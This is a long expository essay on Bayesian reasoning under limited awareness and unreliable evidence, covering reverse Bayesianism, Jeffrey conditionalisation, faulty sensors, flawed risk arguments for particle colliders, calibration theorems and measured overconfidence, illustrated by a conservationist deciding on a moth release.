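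Pettigrew considers Conservatism too strict. Suppose the agent assigns credence 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative, because she has no information about which is more common. She then learns that there are two kinds of liberal. She might reasonably assign 1/4 to each of the four positions, as she would have done if she had known about them from the start. Her credence that Jan is a liberal then rises from 1/3 to 1/2. This seems permissible when she has only the list to go on. But it can't be a general policy, because in Mahtani's coin example, spreading credence evenly over heads, the lion and Stonehenge would raise the credence in tails to 2/3.

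Pettigrew holds that old credences bind an agent only while she still sees the world through them. A new idea can make her step back and reconsider them, typically because she realises that she would have started with different ones if she had thought of it earlier. The effect is usually local, so a new thought about Jan's politics need not change what she believes about the number of white rhinos. He also holds that no norm determines when credences stop binding an agent, so two people who start with the same credences can rationally respond differently to the same idea.

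He does find a reason to change some credences after an expansion. Suppose the agent has a credence of 1/3 in each of Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative, and keeps these credences after realising that Jan may be a leftist, which rules out the other three. She would pay £1 for each of three tickets, one for each position on her old list, that pay £3 if Jan holds that position. She breaks even if Jan holds one of the three and loses £3 if Jan is a leftist, so she can lose but never gain. To avoid this, she has to give the new possibility some probability, but the argument does not determine how much or which of her old credences she should lower.

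### An agent who doubts her own prior

Schipper shows that an agent can follow reverse Bayesianism at every step and still appear to violate it. Suppose the agent is 90% confident in a prior that gives 1/2 to a proposition p and 1/2 to its negation, and 10% confident in a prior that gives them 2/3 and 1/3. These confidence levels are higher-order probabilities, since they concern which probabilities are right. The agent uses the prior she is most confident in, so her working credence in p is 1/2.

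She then becomes aware of another proposition, q, which splits each possibility in two. Reverse Bayesianism requires each refined version of her favoured prior to give p a total of 1/2, but allows many ways of dividing that between p with q and p without q. She considers ten of these versions and divides her 90% confidence equally among them, so each has 9%. She considers only one refined version of the rival prior, the division into 3/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6 used above, and it keeps the full 10%. That version is now more probable than any other, so she adopts it. Her credence in p rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although her total confidence in the versions of each prior has not changed.

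Greater confidence doesn't prevent this. An agent who is 99% confident in the first prior could divide that among 100 versions with 0.99% each, and the rival, at 1%, would still be the most probable. The result depends on the agent choosing the single most probable version. If the agent with 90% confidence averaged over all of them, as Bayesians ordinarily do, her credence in p would be 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.52, both before and after the division. She would also have kept her old credence in p if she had chosen the most probable version but considered only eight versions of her favoured prior, because each would have had 11.25%, more than the rival's 10%.

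Schipper suggests reading the example either as a criticism of reverse Bayesianism or as a more general form of it, suited to ideas that change someone's whole outlook. The criticism seems to count more against picking a single winner than against keeping the ratios. Schipper expects reverse Bayesianism to become more useful in economics, where it makes it easier to compare people who are aware of different things.

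### What people do

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2023) reported two experiments on whether people keep the old ratios. In the first, 344 students in Germany watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190 each, and then estimated the probability of each prize. The experimenters next revealed a hidden urn of 15 balls, each worth either 15 or 375 tokens, and emptied it into the first. The students then gave new estimates, with payments that rewarded honest answers. Some had heard at the start that the urn contained exactly two prizes, while others had heard that new balls might be added.

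Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 participants gave probabilities that added up to exactly 1, leaving nothing for an unseen prize. Most did this even when they had heard that new balls might arrive. Afterwards, their estimates fell by averages of about 0.08 to 0.10 for one old prize and 0.11 to 0.14 for the other. The true proportions fell by 0.08 and 0.12, respectively.

The ratio between the old prizes did not change systematically in three of the four conditions. In the fourth, where students had received the warning and then saw high-value balls, 61 of 100 moved the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other, but the average change was still less than 0.01. These results support reverse Bayesianism better as a description of the average student than of each student, because only about a fifth kept their ratio exactly the same and the others' changes mostly cancelled out.

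In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, 174 students at Warwick Business School drew 30 marbles from each of several virtual urns. After every draw, they estimated the probability of each colour they had seen and of any colour they hadn't. When a new colour appeared, the ratios among the old colours again showed no significant change after correction for the number of tests. But the students gave the new colour and any remaining unseen colours more total probability than they had given all unseen colours before. They expected fewer new colours as they drew more marbles, though about a third still expected one after 30 draws.

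These experiments have a weakness, which Becker (2023) acknowledged when registering a follow-up, *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*. Reverse Bayesianism predicts that the ratio will not change, so it is hard to distinguish people who follow the rule from people who don't reconsider their old estimates. In the follow-up, 241 participants drew 40 marbles from each of three virtual urns, whose contents could change after the 30th, 20th and 10th draws respectively. About half the participants knew only that a change was possible. The others also knew that after any change the urn would have five equally likely colours. Participants in this second group who had thought red twice as probable as blue, and then came to believe that the urn had changed, should have judged the two equally probable.

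Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025), in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, report that people did not systematically depart from reverse Bayesianism when the new world contained parts of the old one. When a change of regime was possible, participants eventually replaced their old model with a completely different one. This is roughly what people should do under Steele and Stefánsson's restriction, since a new colour can be evidence that the old proportions no longer hold. Unlike the conservationist, however, the participants had instructions on when to start looking for a change.

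## How should an agent allow for evidence and arguments that may be faulty?

Unlike the participants in those experiments, the conservationist often can't trust what she sees. A drought forecast should make her more confident that there will be a drought, but not certain.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that changes a credence without making it 0 or 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* retells his example of a gambler who sees a cloudy sky, becomes more confident that a racecourse will be muddy, and so becomes more confident that a horse called Mudrunner will win. Under Jeffrey's rule, the gambler keeps his old credences in a win given mud and given no mud, and averages them using his new credence in mud. For a hypothesis H and uncertain evidence E:

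new P(H) = P(H | E) × new P(E) + P(H | not E) × new P(not E)

The conservationist's credence that the moth would eat the cactus is 0.6 given a drought and 0.9 given no drought. If a doubtful forecast raises her credence in a drought from 0.5 to 0.8, her new credence that the moth would eat the cactus is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66. If she were certain of the drought, this credence would be 0.6, as under ordinary conditionalisation.

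The rule takes the 0.8 as given, so she still has to decide how far to trust the forecast. It can also go wrong if she later learns something about the source. In Jonathan Weisberg's example, an agent sees a jelly bean that looks reddish and becomes more confident that it is red. If she then learns that the lighting is tricky, she should become less confident. But before she looked, she considered the lighting irrelevant to the bean's colour, and Jeffrey's rule preserves that independence when she applies it to "the bean is red", so learning about the lighting can't lower her confidence. She could avoid this by applying the rule to more detailed possibilities, such as "the bean is red and the lighting is normal", but only if she thought of tricky lighting before she looked.

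Trpin (2019) argues that Jeffrey conditionalization is not always safe, even when the conditional credences should stay fixed, because some sequences of uncertain observations can lead an agent astray although none of the observations is misleading.

### A detector that may be stuck

The agent can instead include the source in her model. Suppose the conservationist has released some moths at a trial site and installed a sensor in a nearby nature reserve to detect whether they have spread there. The sensor is always accurate when it works, but there is a 5% chance that it is stuck on "yes".

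The sensor reports "yes". It was certain to do so if the moths had arrived and had a 0.05 probability of doing so if they hadn't, so the report favours their arrival by 20 to 1. If her credence in their arrival was 0.1, it rises to about 0.69.

A thousand more "yes" reports from the same sensor add no evidence, because a stuck sensor would produce them just as surely as a working one surrounded by moths. The likelihood ratio stays at 20 to 1. If she treated the reports as independent, she would multiply the ratio by 20 for each one and end up with more than 10^1300 to 1.

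She would learn more by taking the sensor somewhere that certainly has no moths. If it reports "no" there, it wasn't stuck, and its reports from the reserve are conclusive. Testing it in a cage full of moths would be useless, because a stuck sensor would report "yes" there too.

More sensors would also help. If each has an independent 5% chance of being stuck, two "yes" reports favour the moths' arrival by 400 to 1, and three by 8,000 to 1. But if there is also a 1% chance that a manufacturing fault has jammed all of them, the ratio cannot exceed 100 to 1, however many she buys.

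### Learning about a source from its reports

An agent can learn about a claim and the reliability of its source at the same time. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model an instrument that is either fully reliable or a randomiser, which gives a positive report with some fixed probability whether or not the claim is true. The agent starts with a credence in the claim and another in the instrument's reliability, and each report can change both.

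Suppose the conservationist has a credence of 0.5 that a sensor is reliable, and thinks an unreliable one reports "yes" half the time. If her credence that the moths have arrived is 0.9, a "yes" raises it to 0.96 and raises her credence that the sensor is reliable to 0.64. If her credence in their arrival is only 0.1, a "yes" raises it to 0.25 but lowers her credence that the sensor is reliable to 0.17. The improbable report counts against the sensor because a reliable one would probably have reported "no".

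Repeated reports are informative in this model because a random sensor would soon give conflicting ones. It would have about a one in 1,000 chance of giving ten "yes" reports in a row. Ten such reports would raise her credence in the moths' arrival from 0.1 to 0.99.

Bovens and Hartmann also found that two positive reports from one instrument can be stronger evidence than one from each of two independent instruments. Suppose a sensor has a 20% chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, reports "yes" at random 20% of the time. Two "yes" reports from it favour the moths' arrival by about 7 to 1, while one from each of two such sensors favours it by about 5 to 1. Consistent reports from a single sensor suggest that it isn't random, and when the agent has very little trust in her instruments, that evidence can matter more than independence.

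Claveau's *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* criticises the model for treating unreliable sources as randomisers. This assumption matters a great deal for the stuck sensor, because its reports are consistent whether or not it works.

Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, show that people who see the same evidence can end up disagreeing more because they started with different views of how reliable its sources were. This can happen even if their views on the question itself do not affect how they interpret the evidence.

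### When every witness agrees

Further agreement adds nothing in the case of the stuck sensor, but in other cases it can reduce confidence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, consider a police line-up in which each witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. There is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, for example because the suspect looks conspicuous. If it is, every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

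If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before any witness arrives, the probability of guilt peaks at about 0.94 after three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 0.52 after 13. In a fair line-up, all 13 witnesses would pick a guilty suspect only about once in 5,000 cases, but in a biased line-up they would all pick the suspect about a quarter of the time. Their agreement is therefore strong evidence that the line-up is biased, and a biased line-up provides no information about guilt.

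Gunn and colleagues connect this with a Talmudic rule under which a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to convict. They acknowledge that judges who talk to each other are not independent, so the exact curves are unlikely to be right. The qualitative result depends less on the numbers, but it requires a fault that produces agreement more reliably than the truth does, and enough reports for the difference to show.

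### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Calculations can fail in the same way. Cryptographic software often checks whether a number is prime by running the Rabin–Miller test many times. Each round wrongly accepts a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds reduce the chance of error to 2^−128, or about 3 in 10^39. But a cosmic ray could flip a bit in the computer's memory and make the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues put the chance of this at about 2.6 in 10^13 for a program that has spent a month in memory without error correction. Extra rounds can't reduce this risk, which is more than 10^24 times the calculated one.

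Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this reasoning to scientific reports that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the report's argument is sound. The report gives the probability of X if A is true, but someone deciding what to do needs the overall probability:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is one in 10,000. Multiplying the last two figures gives a risk of one in ten million from the possibility of a flaw. The possibility that the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion, so the overall risk is about one in ten million, 100 times the reported figure.

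People sometimes call the probability that an argument or model gives them their "inside view". The essay *What's this probability you're reporting?* objects that such numbers are ambiguous, while a credence that takes everything into account is well defined. One reader suggests treating the inside view as a probability conditional on the model being correct. That gives the number a clear meaning, but an agent who bets on it ignores the possibility that the model is wrong.

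Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in an argument can mean the true risk is lower than reported when the reported probability is moderate. But a reported risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, so almost any plausible risk if the argument is flawed will raise the overall estimate. Similarly, doubts about an argument for near-certainty will usually lower the probability.

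Not every tiny probability is suspect. A particular ticket in a billion-ticket lottery has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. The organisers may have rigged the lottery, but we have no reason to expect them to favour this ticket over the others, so the probability stays about the same. The correction for a possible flaw is large only when the argument itself makes the event seem so improbable.

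### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

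These cases show that serious errors happen even when the stakes are high, but not how often, since people remember them because they went wrong. Ord and colleagues also cite several error rates:

- One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the top journals.
- Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations.
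- About 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or transcription.

None of these figures is a good estimate of how often a carefully checked safety report reaches the wrong conclusion, because most rounding errors are harmless and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. But the figures make a one-in-a-billion chance of error very hard to defend. One in 1,000 seems a reasonable starting point for an argument that few outsiders have checked.

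Longer arguments offer more opportunities for error, but how their claims fit together also matters. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) discuss how engineers can estimate their confidence that a system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby used to multiply the confidence in all the claims supporting a conclusion, or add up the doubts about them. They no longer recommend this for general use, because it always gives low confidence and takes little account of how the claims fit together. Two claims that support the same conclusion in different ways can make it more secure than either would alone.

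### The particle colliders

One test case is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle collider in the United States. Before it opened, some people worried that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year. It relied on evidence from cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars.

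Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this analysis. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far greater than the calculated risk.

In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because even if such disasters were common, anyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had escaped. They corrected for this using data on when planets form and concluded that the risk was less than one in a trillion per year. This limit was lower than the original one, so finding a flaw in a safety argument does not by itself show that the danger is greater.

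The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN raised similar fears about black holes. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, concluded that the collider was safe because any microscopic black holes should evaporate almost at once and cosmic rays cause more energetic collisions in nature. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano added further arguments the same year. If black holes did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. Even if black holes were stable and neutral, any that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

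Ord and colleagues think this combination is much stronger than any of its parts, but still not sufficient. They suppose, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the second term of the formula would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw were one in 10,000, the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument establishing this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 and objects that this estimate is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

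The LHC has since run for years without disaster. This is weak evidence about the argument, since we would almost certainly have seen the same result if the risk had been one in a million.

### Guessing the risk given a flaw

The weakest part of the method is the estimate of P(X | not A). Ord and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has much idea what this probability was for the LHC. In the example with a reported risk of one in a billion, raising P(X | not A) from one in 10,000 to one in 100 raises the overall risk to one in 100,000. Lowering it to one in a million instead reduces the overall risk to one in 500 million. The formula therefore shows that this estimate matters most, but the agent still has to make it.

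Sometimes a rough guess of the risk if an argument is flawed is enough. Suppose the moth's supplier has a study that puts the chance of damage to native plants at one in a million, and the conservationist thinks there is a 5% chance that the study is flawed. In the original decision, the release had an expected utility of 56. If the damage would reduce utility by 1,000, she should release the moth however likely damage is if the study is flawed, because even certain damage in that case would lower the expected utility by only 50. If the damage would reduce utility by 56,000, she should release the moth only if the chance of damage given a flawed study is below about 2%. She can then ask whether what she knows about similar moths supports a figure below 2%, which is easier than estimating the chance from nothing.

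*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people managing risk often have to rely on imprecise and contested expert judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. But numerical estimates of risk can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose managers relied on low estimates even though engineers were worried about how its seals would perform in the cold.

Another objection is that the method could inflate any small risk and so forbid almost everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way it could, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. This answer works for pencils but is less helpful when someone has described a mechanism, however speculative, because the risks may no longer balance and a large enough disaster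 can make even a tiny difference between them important. The formula contains no rule for when to ignore such a mechanism.

A second argument can reduce the risk more reliably than a better guess can. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk is one in 10,000 when both are flawed, this possibility adds one in ten billion to the total risk, which is less than the reported risk. But if there is a one in 10,000 chance that the arguments share a mistaken assumption, it adds about one in 100 million and again makes up most of the total. Adding arguments therefore helps less when they may share a mistaken assumption, just as a manufacturing fault limited the value of adding sensors.

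### Faults that are not on the list

"Not A" covers every possible flaw, including those nobody has thought of, so P(X | not A) is hard to estimate for the same reason that the likelihood of a catch-all is. An agent can calculate more precisely by modelling particular faults, but the result then depends on whether she has listed the right faults.

Suppose the conservationist's sensor has a 5% chance of being stuck on "yes", but she thinks the only possible fault is answering at random. After 20 "yes" reports, she calculates that the evidence favours the moths' arrival by about 20 million to 1, when the correct ratio is still 20 to 1. If she had also allowed even a 0.1% chance that the sensor was stuck, her ratio would have been at most 1,000 to 1. She could have avoided most of the error by giving the right kind of fault a small probability, but she would have had to think of that fault first.

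An agent can look for faults she has missed as well as for more data. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend searching for "defeaters", reasons why a safety argument might fail, and resolving each one or showing that the remaining risk is negligible. Ord and colleagues suggest having other people repeat the calculations independently and a "red team" look for faults in the assessment. Tegmark and Bostrom did something similar for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, but only after it had been running for five years.

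## Can an agent judge how well calibrated its own confidence is?

Tegmark and Bostrom could find a flaw in the collider report because its argument was written down. Much of a forecaster's confidence comes from judgment she could not explain step by step, but she can still compare that confidence with what happened.

Suppose the conservationist has made 100 forecasts about whether a released insect would survive its first winter. The table groups them by the probability she stated.

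| Stated probability of survival | Forecasts | Insect survived | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 12 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 |

She is well calibrated at 0.2 but overconfident at 0.6 and 0.9. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If 0.6 had been right, the chance of 12 or fewer survivals in 30 would have been about 2%, and if 0.9 had been right, the chance of 14 or fewer in 20 would have been about 1%.

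Calibration is only part of what makes forecasts good. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second.

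The Brier score is the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, and the refinement score is low if the forecaster separates cases that turn out differently. The conservationist has a calibration score of 0.020 and a refinement score of 0.194, for a total of 0.214. If she had said 0.36 every time, which is the overall survival rate, she would have been perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score would have been worse, at 0.230.

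### Why a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. Suppose someone checks her forecasts on an infinite series of days, choosing each day before its outcome is known, for example every day on which she says roughly 0.6. She must assign probability 1 to the event's frequency on those days approaching her average forecast for them.

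This is because she never expects to err in a particular direction. Suppose her credence in rain tomorrow is 0.6, and rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. She thinks the outcome will exceed her forecast by 0.4 with probability 0.6 and fall short of it by 0.6 with probability 0.4, so her expected error is zero. The same is true every day, whatever has happened so far, so she expects the errors to cancel out. The checker has to choose the days in advance because he could otherwise pick only the dry ones.

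This proof uses only the forecaster's own credences, so it does not show that she will in fact be calibrated. Dawid found the result troubling. Suppose each day she names a temperature and thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to be above or below it. After 100 days, the maximum has been above her figure 80 times. By her own credences, the chance of 80 or more was less than one in a billion. But she already knew the record when she chose her latest figure, so if she now raises it because of the record, she is incoherent. The same applies if she looks at her table and changes her next 0.6 to 0.4.

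Dawid thought that she should change it anyway, treating her credences like a statistical forecasting system, which people use while it seems to work and modify when it clearly doesn't. He admitted that the modified forecasts weren't guaranteed to be better. But he was unwilling to give probability zero to something as ordinary as being miscalibrated, and the theorem made him less confident that coherence is always the right standard.

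In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane replied that the theorem describes someone who has anticipated every future discovery and decided how she would respond to each. Nobody can do this, as Binmore said of large worlds, so the conservationist's record can still give her a reason to reconsider her confidence.

The theorem also depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, report that without feedback, a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if she considers them independent. An example from Dorst (2020), in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, shows why. An urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone will draw one coin and toss it 100 times, and you must forecast all the tosses beforehand. You should give heads a probability of 0.6 on every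 toss, although you know that the tosses will land either all heads or all tails, so your forecasts will be miscalibrated.

### Forecasting against an opponent

Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be sure of calibration whatever happened, but he left the possibility open. Oakes (1985) ruled it out in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*. An opponent who knew the forecaster's credences and controlled the weather could keep her from being calibrated. If she gave rain a probability of 0.3, for example, he could make it rain with probability 0.8. For every forecast, he would choose a different probability from hers, so the frequencies would never match what she said. She could allow for such an opponent in her credences, but he would then base his choices on the new forecasts.

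The forecaster can defeat her opponent by choosing her forecasts partly at random. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that this lets her bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

In one simple method, the forecaster gives the chance of rain only as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and keeps a record for each value. If the record for some value is accurate or empty, she announces that value. Otherwise, since it can't rain too seldom after forecasts of 0 or too often after forecasts of 1, there must be two neighbouring values, say 0.4 and 0.5, where it has rained too often after the lower forecast and too seldom after the higher one. She picks one of the two at random, with odds that depend on the size of the errors. The opponent must choose the weather before he knows her pick. Rain would make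 the record worse for 0.4 but better for 0.5, and a dry day would do the opposite, so he can't expect to gain from either.

Gupta and Ramdas (2022) proved in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the error of such methods shrinks in general no faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 100 times as many forecasts.

The method requires no knowledge of meteorology, so good calibration alone is poor evidence that someone understands the weather. Foster and Hart conclude that people should test experts by their Brier scores instead.

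### Must a Bayesian be certain of finding the truth?

Dawid's theorem is one of several results on which Bayesians must be certain of long-run success. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that they make a kind of arrogance compulsory. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

In Belot's main example, an agent sees the digits of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s one at a time and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. Both answers remain possible however many digits she has seen. Belot calls her open-minded if, whatever she has seen so far, some continuation would bring her credence that the sequence is periodic to at least one half and another would bring it below one half. An opponent could then show her a repeating pattern until her credence reaches one half, add irregular digits until it falls below, and repeat this forever, so that she never settles on an answer. Yet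 a Bayesian must give a total probability of zero to all the sequences on which she would fail.

Belot adds that in one mathematical sense, these failures are typical. Suppose two players build the sequence by taking turns adding as many digits as they like, and one of them wants the agent to fail. That player can make the agent change her mind on each of his turns, so he wins whatever the other player does. He could also make any Bayesian forecaster miscalibrated by adding a long enough run of digits that go against her forecasts. Belot accepts that other methods of inquiry also fail on typical sequences, but he objects that a Bayesian may not even admit that she might fail.

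In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues reply that this sense of "typical" is a poor guide to modesty. If a coin is fair, the frequency of heads approaches one half with probability 1. But sequences in which it does so are atypical in Belot's sense, so an agent required to give typical sequences some probability could not believe that a coin was fair. A stricter version of the standard would require her to be certain that the percentage of heads will swing forever between close to 0 and close to 100. Cisewski and colleagues would rather judge modesty by whether investigators who disagree can settle their dispute with new evidence.

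Nielsen and Stewart answer in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that Belot does not need such a standard. He objects that Bayesianism forbids modesty, so he needs to claim only that it is sometimes permissible to give failure a positive probability. That claim still allows someone else to be certain that a coin is fair. This is the better reading of Belot, and it does not undermine his objection.

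Nielsen and Stewart answer the charge by developing a reply from the philosopher Adam Elga, who gives up countable additivity. This is the rule that if the possibilities on an infinite list exclude one another, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. It does not allow a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, because the tickets' equal probabilities would add up to zero or infinity instead of 1. The statistician Bruno de Finetti thought people should be free to believe in such a lottery. Without the rule, every ticket can have probability zero while the probability that some ticket wins is 1. Elga showed that an agent may then also give a positive probability to never reaching the truth.

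A simple case shows how this can happen. An agent gives probability 0.9 to the digits coming from a fair coin forever. She gives 0.1 to a story in which someone draws a number from de Finetti's lottery, tosses the coin that many times and then writes 0s forever. In that lottery, the probability of drawing a number below any given limit is zero. Any finite run of digits is therefore equally probable under both stories, so her credence in the lottery story stays at 0.1 whatever she sees. She accepts a 10% chance that her credence in the true story will stay below one half forever.

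But her credence would still be 0.1 after a million 0s in a row, which seems a lot to accept for the sake of modesty. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that the credences defended by Elga and by Nielsen and Stewart are deceptive rather than modest. In this case, at least, the agent can expect to fail only because she learns nothing from evidence that looks highly relevant.

*For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* (Weatherson 2016) keeps countable additivity but represents belief by a set of probability functions. It counts the agent as successful only if, from some point on, every function in the set is on the right side of one half. In Weatherson's example, each function gives half its weight to an ordinary open-minded function and the other half to a list of sequences on which that ordinary function would never stop changing its verdict. The functions differ in how they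 divide that second half among the sequences.

Every function in the set gives the list a probability of one half. However many digits the agent has seen, some function has put that half on sequences that are already refuted, so it now behaves like the ordinary function and keeps changing its verdict if the true sequence is on the list. In that case the set never settles, so the agent gives her own failure a probability of at least one half. Weatherson compares the set to a parliament, which can be modest even if none of its members is.

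This proves that open-mindedness and modesty are compatible, which is all Weatherson claims for it. He says no rational person would have these credences. The modesty also applies to only one question and disappears once the digits repeat a pattern twice and begin it a third time. His reply still seems the most promising of those that accept Belot's premise, because his agent can learn whether the sequence is periodic. But none of the replies helps the conservationist decide whether to trust her 0.6 this season. For that she needs evidence about finite records.

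### How often stated confidence is right

Dawid cites research from the 1970s that found that experienced weather forecasters were well calibrated on the whole. They make many similar forecasts and learn each outcome within a day or so.

People do much worse in laboratory studies that ask them for ranges. According to a draft report by the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP 2008), ranges that should have contained the right answer half the time typically did so only 20–40% of the time. Ranges that should have missed it 2% of the time missed it 5–50% of the time.

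Scientists are also overconfident about their measurements. Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, compared past estimates of constants such as the speed of light with the best modern values. CCSP presents their work as evidence that overconfidence extends to technical judgments, including the officially recommended values, which are supposed to allow for every source of error.

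In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) studied about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by the combined uncertainty, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared uncertainties. For example, results of 80 ± 3 and 100 ± 4 differ by 20, which is 4 times their combined uncertainty of 5. If the stated uncertainties are right and the errors follow a normal distribution, 95% of pairs should differ by no more than 1.96 times their combined uncertainty.

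| Measurements | More than 2 units apart | More than 5 units apart | 95% of pairs are within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 units |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 units |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 units |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 units |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 9.0 units |
| Expected if errors are normal | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 units |

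So disagreements of more than 5 units are tens of thousands of times more common than they should be, and more than 100,000 times more common for physical constants. The figures for constants cover only seven quantities, and measurements of Newton's gravitational constant account for part of the excess. But the pattern is similar in every field, and Bailey found that leaving out results from before 2000 did not help in most of them.

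The typical size of the stated uncertainties was fairly accurate, but occasional errors were far larger than those uncertainties implied. In 1996, a German team published a value for the gravitational constant that was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one, and it took eight years to trace the mistake to an assumption about one part of the apparatus. At CERN's LEP collider, nobody considered for the first five years that nearby electric trains might be affecting measurements of the Z boson's mass.

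Bailey suggests that researchers' checks catch most large errors but miss a few, much as other complex systems occasionally fail badly. His figures may understate the problem, because measurements that agree can share an error. Physics results published around the same time agree better than those published further apart, which suggests that expectations or shared methods influence them.

### Being wrong without being irrational

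Poor calibration does not prove that someone has reasoned badly. In a survey by Dorst, people answering general-knowledge questions were 64% confident on average and right 44% of the time. Psychologists usually call such a gap irrational overconfidence. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023), Dorst asks when the gap justifies concluding that people are irrational.

Poor calibration doesn't always indicate poor reasoning. The urn of double-sided coins is one example. In another, a tester starts with questions on which someone is perfectly calibrated, then secretly removes every true claim. None of the remaining claims that she holds with 80% confidence is true, but her reasoning is no worse than before. Dorst concludes that researchers should first work out how a rational person would score on the same test, then compare people's scores with that result.

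The conservationist mainly wants her next forecast to be good, so she can use a poor record even if she is not to blame for it. But she needs to know how its cases were selected. If a colleague had kept only the forecasts whose outcomes surprised everyone, using them to adjust her confidence would make her far too cautious.

### Correcting confidence by its record

The simplest correction is to replace a stated credence with the fraction of past claims held at that credence that turned out to be true. Using the table, the conservationist would change 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.9 to 0.7. In the original moth decision, a credence of 0.4 reduces the expected utility of the release from 56 to 34, but she would still go ahead. If only one in twenty releases given a 0.6 chance had worked, as in the worse record imagined earlier, she would change 0.6 to 0.05 and keep pulling up the cactus by hand.

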